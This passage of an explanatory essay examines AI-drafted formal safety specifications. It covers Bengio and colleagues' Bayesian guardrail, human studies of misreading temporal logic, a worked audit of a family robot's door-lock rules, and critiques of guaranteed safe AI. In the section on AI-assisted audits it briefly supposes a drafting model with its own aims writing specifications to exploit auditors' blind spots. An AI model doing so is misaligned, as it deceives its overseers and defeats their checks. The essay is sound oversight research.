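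These correlations can replace the guess that half of all misses are shared, which corresponds to φ of about 0.47. If three drafters each miss a clause 10% of the time and a shared cause again explains the overlap, all three would miss it about 4.2% of the time with the correlation among Kohli's judges, and about 2.3% of the time with the correlation that Hossain and colleagues found. Both figures are far below the 10% for one drafter and far above the 0.1% for three independent drafters. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation for drafts of safety specifications, and it may be higher for unusual cases.

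Testers would have trouble measuring the joint miss rate well. Confirming a rate of one in a thousand would take several thousand requirements for which people already know the right clauses. For the much higher reliability that aircraft software needs, Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence.

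A smaller test can still help people choose how to combine drafts. Hossain and colleagues found that the best voting method depends on whether errors are shared by most judges or concentrated in a small group, and they recommend using trusted examples to choose the method beforehand. People could also ask someone who has not seen the models' drafts to write one. A human drafter has blind spots, as Knight and Leveson's students did, but these may differ from the blind spots of models trained on the same text as each other.

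### A drafter that keeps its uncertainty

Keeping every prohibition from several drafts treats each draft as possibly right and lets any one of them block an action. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a more careful version of this idea, a guardrail that estimates the risk of each action an AI agent proposes and blocks those that are too risky. The guardrail doesn't choose actions itself. Bengio's later proposal, Scientist AI (2025), also relies on a non-agentic model, which explains and predicts but pursues no goals in the world. Such a model, used as a drafter, would have no goals of its own to write into a specification.

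The paper illustrates the approach with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the members vote on whether an action is harmful, the right one may be outvoted. If they follow whoever predicts the most harm, they can't underestimate the danger, but one member with an absurdly pessimistic theory could block every action. The guardrail therefore takes into account how plausible each theory is.

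Formally, a theory τ is a hypothesis about how the world works and how likely harm is in it, so it can include a reading of what "harm" means. The guardrail starts with a prior weight P(τ) for each theory and updates it as data D arrive, which gives the posterior weight

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) · P(D | τ)

Let x be the situation together with the proposed action, H the event that harm occurs, and τ* the true theory. Bengio and colleagues prove a simple bound for data in which every observation is an independent sample from the same source. Once there is enough data,

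P(H | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(H | x, τ̃, D)

where τ̃ is the theory with the highest product of plausibility and predicted harm, P(τ | D) · P(H | x, τ, D). In words, the true probability of harm is no higher than the probability under the most worrying theory that is still plausible. The theorem doesn't say how much data is enough, and an agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions influence what it sees next.

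Their other main bound drops the independence assumption. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm then never exceeds the highest estimate among the theories it has kept, provided that

α < δ · P(τ*)

The robot that considers taking a man's car keys shows how this works. Suppose he has been drinking, and the guardrail has three readings of "hurt" with these made-up numbers and no data yet:

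| Reading of "hurt" | Weight | Probability that taking the keys hurts him |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily injury | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Injury or serious distress | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Anything he objects to | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Suppose the guardrail blocks anything with a risk above 0.2. The weighted average of the three estimates is about 0.08, so a guardrail that used the average would let the robot take the keys. With α = 0.1, the cautious guardrail keeps only the top two readings, whose highest estimate is 0.10, so the robot can still take the keys. With α = 0.04, it keeps all three and blocks the action. If the family did mean "anything he objects to", a 95% guarantee (δ = 0.05) requires an α below 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025.

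A drafter that writes a single formula effectively gives one reading all the weight. Listing several readings improves on this because the model can then rank them wrongly without causing harm, as long as the true one is on the list and α is small enough.

### How the prior lets the drafter's values back in

The proof requires P(τ*) to be greater than zero. If the model never considered the reading people meant, that reading has zero prior weight, no positive α meets the condition, and the bound guarantees nothing. A model will probably write the list of readings for a requirement in ordinary language. A drafter that understands harm as damage to bodies and property might list fifty readings, none of which counts humiliation as harm. The experiment by Sosso and colleagues suggests how large this problem could be, since Claude's lists of admissible readings rarely included the one the expert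 had chosen. Those lists covered only problems Claude had already missed, but people need a list most when the first reading is wrong.

The prior weight that the drafter gives the true reading also matters. A developer who sets α to 0.001 and wants a 95% guarantee is assuming that this weight is above 2%, which nobody can check without knowing which reading is true. A model that finds the true reading silly might give it 0.1%, so whether the guarantee holds can depend on the drafter's opinion of what people could reasonably mean.

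Data correct bad priors only when the readings predict different observations. Bengio and colleagues give the example of one theory that describes when harm occurs and another that describes when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit them equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays where the prior set it. In the household, two readings might differ only over a child who is quietly miserable and whom nobody asks. Years of incident reports won't distinguish them, so the model's initial guess about their relative weight remains unchanged. The paper's answer is to make α small enough that both readings stay under consideration.

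The guardrails can be too cautious. Bengio and colleagues tested them on a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly picks one of ten options and the game ends in an explosion if a reward is too high. With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward, while with an α close to 1 it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. There were 1,024 possible descriptions of the rewards, all equally likely at the start, and the true one was always among them. Even under those ideal conditions, the theorem gives a 95% guarantee only for an α below about 0.00005. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, along with errors in the network that estimates the weights and the computing needed to estimate them.

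In the game, the episode ended when the guardrail rejected every option. A water plant can't end the situation that way. If closing the valve is harmful under one reading and leaving it open is harmful under another, the guardrail blocks both, even though one of them has to happen.

The bound also assumes that one theory is true. When a family disagrees about whether the robot may stop a grandfather with dementia from walking into the snow, no single reading is what they all meant. A guardrail that blocks any action that is harmful under any plausible reading would give each relative a veto over the robot, and these vetoes would conflict if the son wants him restrained and the daughter doesn't. People have to settle that disagreement before the weights mean anything.

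Bengio and colleagues also leave open how to turn a sentence into a set of formal readings with probabilities. They consider it impractical to label enough examples by hand and suggest that a model could learn the task. Using several drafters could help, because their combined list would lack the right reading only if all of them missed it. If each misses it 10% of the time, and their misses are correlated as strongly as in the two judging studies, the combined list would lack it in about 2% to 4% of cases. People can also add readings. The daughter who knows that her father panics behind closed doors may be the only one to suggest that a locked door hurts him.

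## Auditing the draft

A verifier can prove that a system obeys an AI-drafted specification, but only people can check that the specification matches what they meant. They can do this audit with or without AI help. Using several drafters can fill some gaps, but somebody still has to accept or reject a text. The case for AI drafting therefore depends on the audit.

Dalrymple's proposal relies on a specification being far shorter and clearer than the plan it constrains. Nobody could review every movement that a household robot might make in a year, but a safety team can read eighty clauses. However, the few experiments on whether people understand such clauses well enough to notice a bad one have had discouraging results.

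### How well people read formal specifications

At MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, Siu, Leahy and Mann (*STL*, 2023) showed 62 adults a simulated game of capture the flag with a set of rules for the blue team's robots. The rules were in signal temporal logic, which works like the logic of the water plant drafts. Participants had to decide whether the rules guaranteed a win, allowed a plan that loses, or were impossible for any plan to satisfy. Each person judged 30 cases and earned extra money for right answers.

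On average they got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Unfamiliar symbols don't explain this. Siu and colleagues presented the rules as formulas, as indented English text and as decision trees, and accuracy did not differ significantly among the three. Familiarity with formal methods was only weakly associated with higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.28), and the thirteen participants who counted as familiar were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

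People also tended to err in the worst direction for an audit. They usually recognized a valid specification, but when the rules allowed a loss, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. An auditor instead needs to look for one terrible plan that the rules permit.

None of the participants had checked rules for this game before, and the researchers don't claim that 45% would hold for real audits. Auditors who know their own system might do better, but they would also have more to read. *The Illusion of Understanding* (Foy, 2023) quotes Siu calling the rule sets "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

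The same laboratory then tried a remedy in a follow-up also titled *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024). The study used active learning, a teaching method in which people work with the material instead of only reading it. Accuracy averaged 65%, but participants who got active learning, with or without feedback, did not do significantly better than those who got none, so the higher average can't be attributed to the method. Siu is a co-author, so this isn't an independent replication.

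People with training in temporal logic misread it too. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after two of them heard a roboticist introduce the logic with a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They collected typical errors from 90 students, then had three more groups translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

| Share of wrong answers | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
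|---|---|---|---|
| Formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English into formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

People read formulas more accurately than they wrote them, which helps because an auditor mostly reads. But they still misread about one clause in every five or six, so an auditor could misread about 13 to 16 clauses in a draft of eighty. People often assumed an "always" that the formula lacked. Without the □ that means "at every moment", the clause "if there is smoke, the door is unlocked" applies only to the first moment of the robot's operation.

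The 57 students did better when they had to decide whether a particular sequence of events satisfied a formula. Greenman and colleagues found signs of a misconception in about one in eight of these answers. Lucky guesses explain part of the improvement, since each answer was either yes or no.

Asking readers for their opinion of a specification only measures whether it looks right to them. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in a specification language rated AI-written specifications for 14 functions about as highly as the reference versions. The rules that lost the game also looked right to many of Siu's participants.

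Siu and colleagues suggest showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid, and putting example plans next to the rules. They offer both as ideas to test. Each gives people a more concrete task than judging whether a formula is right, and an audit can do the same.

### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a family wants its robot to lock the front door at night, and gives the drafting model the requirement "never trap anyone in the house". The grandfather has dementia and once walked out into the snow. The model returns two clauses:

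□ (smoke → open)

□ ((asks ∧ ¬listed) → ◇<sub>[0,1]</sub> open)

Here "smoke" is true while the smoke alarm sounds, "open" while the front door is unlocked, and "asks" when someone inside asks to go out. "Listed" is true if that person is on a list of people who shouldn't go out alone. The symbol ◇<sub>[0,1]</sub> means "at some moment within the next minute".

The audit begins with someone who hasn't seen the requirement, perhaps a neighbour who knows some logic, writing down in plain words what the draft demands. She writes that the door must be unlocked whenever the smoke alarm sounds, and that anyone who asks to go out and isn't on the list must find it unlocked at some moment in the next minute. She adds that the robot may otherwise lock the door at any hour and for any length of time. No formula in the draft states this last point, but it matters most, because a specification permits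 whatever it doesn't forbid.

Next, the family needs distinguishing cases to rule on, which software can compute. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a program that keeps every formula up to a certain size that fits the user's verdicts so far. It picks two of these formulas, constructs a sequence of events that satisfies only one, and asks the user for a verdict.

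In one example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. When the user rejected the sequence "pickup, pickup, delivery", the program eliminated a candidate formula that required only that some delivery follow every pickup. It reached the intended formula after 16 verdicts and a hint in ordinary language, or 20 verdicts without the hint. Across 36 target formulas, it needed on average fewer than seven verdicts beyond a starting sample of ten, even with up to 5.1 million candidates. A simulated user gave all the verdicts and always judged correctly, so the experiment shows how few questions can be enough but doesn't test how well people would answer them.

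For the front door, the family compares the draft with some alternatives and gets four cases.

| What happens | Draft | Family's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| A guest who lost her speech after a stroke pulls at the door at midnight, and it stays locked | accepts | unacceptable |
| A guest asks to leave, and the robot unlocks the door for two seconds, then locks it before she gets there | accepts | unacceptable |
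| The carbon monoxide alarm sounds, the grandfather asks to go out, and the door stays locked | accepts | unacceptable |
| A six-year-old asks at 2 a.m. to play in the snow, and the door stays locked | rejects | acceptable |

The two-second case exposes a mistake that a reader of the formula could easily miss, since "at some moment" is true even if that moment is useless. In the last case, the draft is too strict because the child isn't on the list.

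The auditors then ask what each exception permits. Here the exception switches the clause off for everyone on the list. Suppose a friend comes at noon in July to walk the grandfather to his chess club. The grandfather asks to go, and the robot keeps the door locked. The draft allows this, even every day for a year. It also sets no limit on who goes on the list. After an argument, a father could add his sixteen-year-old daughter, and the verifier would still certify a robot that kept her in all weekend. The family decides that listed people may leave with an adult, that adding a name requires the family doctor's agreement, and that each listing expires after a month. They list the six-year-old for the night hours only.

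After that, the people who will live or work around the robot read the plain-language version and look for anyone it leaves out. The grandfather's carer remembers an ambulance crew that stood outside for ten minutes while he lay on the kitchen floor, and she notices that the draft has no variable for people outside the house. The software could not have found this gap, because it builds its cases from the variables in the formulas.

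The revised draft has three clauses:

□ (alarm → open)

□ ((leaving ∧ (¬listed ∨ escorted)) → ◇<sub>[0,1]</sub> □<sub>[0,10]</sub> open)

□ (rescue → ◇<sub>[0,1]</sub> □<sub>[0,10]</sub> open)

"Alarm" now covers smoke, gas and carbon monoxide. "Leaving" is true when someone asks to go out or tries the handle. "Escorted" is true when an adult who isn't on the list is going too, and "rescue" is true when an emergency crew is at the door. The symbol □<sub>[0,10]</sub> means the door stays unlocked for the next ten minutes.

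Last, someone records each ruling with the case, the verdict, the reason, the date and who gave it. Whenever a model revises the draft, a program can rerun the old cases and send the family any changed verdicts. When the draft gains a variable such as "escorted", somebody has to fill in its value for the old cases. The dates help because a ruling made when a child is six shouldn't still govern the door when he is fifteen.

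### The odds of missing a clause

Auditors miss things even when they follow every step. If an auditor catches each wrong clause with probability p, and the draft has k wrong clauses, the chance of missing at least one is

1 − p<sup>k</sup>

An auditor who catches 90% of wrong clauses has about a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of missing at least one in a draft that contains three. An eighty-clause draft in which one clause in ten is wrong contains eight.

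| Chance of catching each wrong clause | Misses at least one of three | Misses at least one of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 99.6% |
| 90% | 27% | 57% |
| 99% | 3% | 8% |

The 50% row is plausible. Siu's participants were right less than half the time about rules that allowed a loss, although they judged whole sets of rules rather than single clauses.

A second auditor helps much more if the two make unrelated mistakes. If each catches 90% of clauses, both will miss a given clause 1% of the time, and the chance of missing at least one of three clauses falls from 27% to 3%. If half of their misses have a common cause, as with similar drafting models, that chance falls only to about 15%. Two auditors from different fields, such as a locksmith and a nurse, may therefore work better together than two engineers who trained together.

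The formula assumes that misses are independent. A tired auditor may miss several clauses in one evening, which makes a perfect audit slightly more likely than the formula predicts but a bad audit much worse. The formula also covers only clauses in the draft, so it doesn't give the probability that an auditor will notice an omission, such as a missing clause about the ambulance crew.

### When AI helps with the audit

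A long draft produces more cases than most people will read, so a model will probably choose the cases, turn them into stories and write the summary. To do this, it has to judge what people would care about, which is the judgement the audit was supposed to check. If the drafting model overlooked ambulance crews, a similar model is unlikely to pick a case about one. A drafting model with aims of its own could also write the draft to exploit what the auditors tend to miss.

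In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) measured a small version of this problem using 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal statement, some faithful and some defective. Many of the faithful statements were harmless rewrites, so a model couldn't score well just by noticing edits. The direct method shows one model both texts and asks whether they match. Their tool instead uses back-translation, as Monty does, and the model that describes the formal statement in English never sees the requirement.

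Each method's score was the average of the share of faithful statements it accepted and the share of defective ones it rejected. Depending on the formal language, the direct method scored between 79.6% and 84.0%, and the back-translation tool between 87.9% and 93.1%. When the describing model also saw the requirement, the share of defects the tool caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points. A model that has been shown the requirement apparently tends to read it into the clause. Human readers may well do the same, which is why the front-door draft went to a neighbour who hadn't seen the requirement.

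Hiding the requirement doesn't remove the model's influence, though. The tool still missed 11.6% of the defective statements in Lean and 5.5% in Dafny, and all of these statements were short. Amster and colleagues also tested a variant in which the comparing model saw the formal text as well. With the strongest comparing model, that variant beat a single model with the same instructions by at most about a point. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether a human auditor reading the model's description would catch more.

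Using another model to check the checker doesn't solve the problem, because that model also needs checking, particularly if the two share errors. Another proof doesn't help, because it needs its own specification. The regress ends when the audit relies on something other than a model's guess about people.

An auditor can compare two formulas in Roy and Huang's logic by searching for a sequence that satisfies one but not the other. Such a sequence either exists or doesn't, so the search doesn't depend on any opinion about human values. Roy and Huang prove that their program ends with a formula equivalent to the intended one if it compares all the candidates, the user's verdicts are right, the vocabulary is fixed and the intended formula is among the candidates. If a model chose the vocabulary, its judgement affects the result before the search begins.

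Someone also has to put each computed sequence of events into words. "The robot keeps a confused man safe indoors" and "the robot locks a man in his house" can describe the same events, but a family might rule differently on each. A bare timeline of who asked for what and when the door opened makes this less likely. The family could also have two people with opposing views describe each sequence.

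People can draw cases from outside the model, using accident reports, complaints or a carer's memory. They can also test an AI-assisted audit by planting faults that the model doesn't know about. If they plant twenty and the audit finds eighteen, the observed catch rate is 90%, though with so few faults the true rate could be roughly 70% to 99%.

At the end of the audit, the people affected decide cases they understand. They may decide hastily or regret the decision later, but the auditors now ask them directly instead of predicting their answers.

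ARIA is funding tools for this kind of work. Ammann wants software that lets people and AI systems write specifications together, moving between everyday language, diagrams and formulas. Other tools would help people articulate goals when the relevant knowledge is hard to put into words or is spread across several people, as with the carer and the ambulance. For auditors, she wants tools that show them counterexamples and let them trace where a particular choice came from. The aim is for a small team to audit the work of a much larger number of AI agents.

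These are still goals, and one of them, "directing attention to where it's most needed", brings the regress back, because a tool that directs people's attention to some parts of a draft also draws it away from others. Siu's results suggest that researchers could evaluate such tools by giving people drafts with known faults and counting how many they miss with and without the tool. Asking users whether they feel more confident would be nearly useless, because the experts in Siu's study were confident even when they were wrong.

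### Whether the variables match the house

Even a faithful formula can fail if its variables don't match the world. Suppose the robot sets "open" to true whenever the lock's motor signals that the bolt is back. In a wet autumn, the wooden door swells and sticks. The motor still sends its signal and all three clauses hold, but the guest is trapped. An auditor therefore has to ask what makes each variable true, and how it could be true when the condition it represents is false.

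Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed safe AI, doubts that anyone will close this gap soon for the dangers that matter most. Like Hatfield-Dodds, he stresses that a proof about a model may not hold in the world. For example, the engineers of the Perseverance Mars lander used a formal tool to show that bugs would not make its software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk. Dickson expects that people will at best get guarantees about rough approximations of physical behaviour over short periods.

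Harms to bodies and minds are even harder to model. Dickson notes that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. He also asks how a buyer would know that a proof describes the actual machine, including its wiring and any hidden defects, rather than its blueprint. The open challenges in Ammann's programme include the same problem of how someone who didn't produce a proof can trust that it applies to the system in question.

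One reader objected that Dickson was attacking a stronger claim than the proposals make. For DNA, the proposals claim only that a machine cannot make certain pathogens.

Steve Omohundro, whose paper with Tegmark was one of those Dickson criticized, agreed with most of the specific points but drew a different conclusion. He replied that engineers can design new systems so that their safety is easy to prove, and don't have to verify whatever already exists. He argued that physics already has complete laws for everyday phenomena and that each branch of engineering has formal models and design rules based on them. He also expected AI systems to make proofs take much less work. When someone asked whether he hoped to prove that a brain-like AI would always act safely, he answered that his focus was on protecting infrastructure, such as software and hardware, from AI attacks.

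Another participant in the exchange thought even this was too optimistic for some harms. Programmers can prove that their own program behaves as designed, but to prove that it never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server, they would need a model of every server it might contact. The front-door draft similarly covers the people in the house and the crew outside, but not the neighbour whose path the robot ices over when it washes the step.

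Omohundro's advice would still improve the door. The family could fit a lock with an inside handle that draws the bolt mechanically, whatever the motor does. The auditors would need to check the handle and bolt instead of a sensor, a motor and a program, and someone could try the handle once a month. But a handle that works for every guest also works for the grandfather, so the family would have to find another way to keep him from walking out into the snow.
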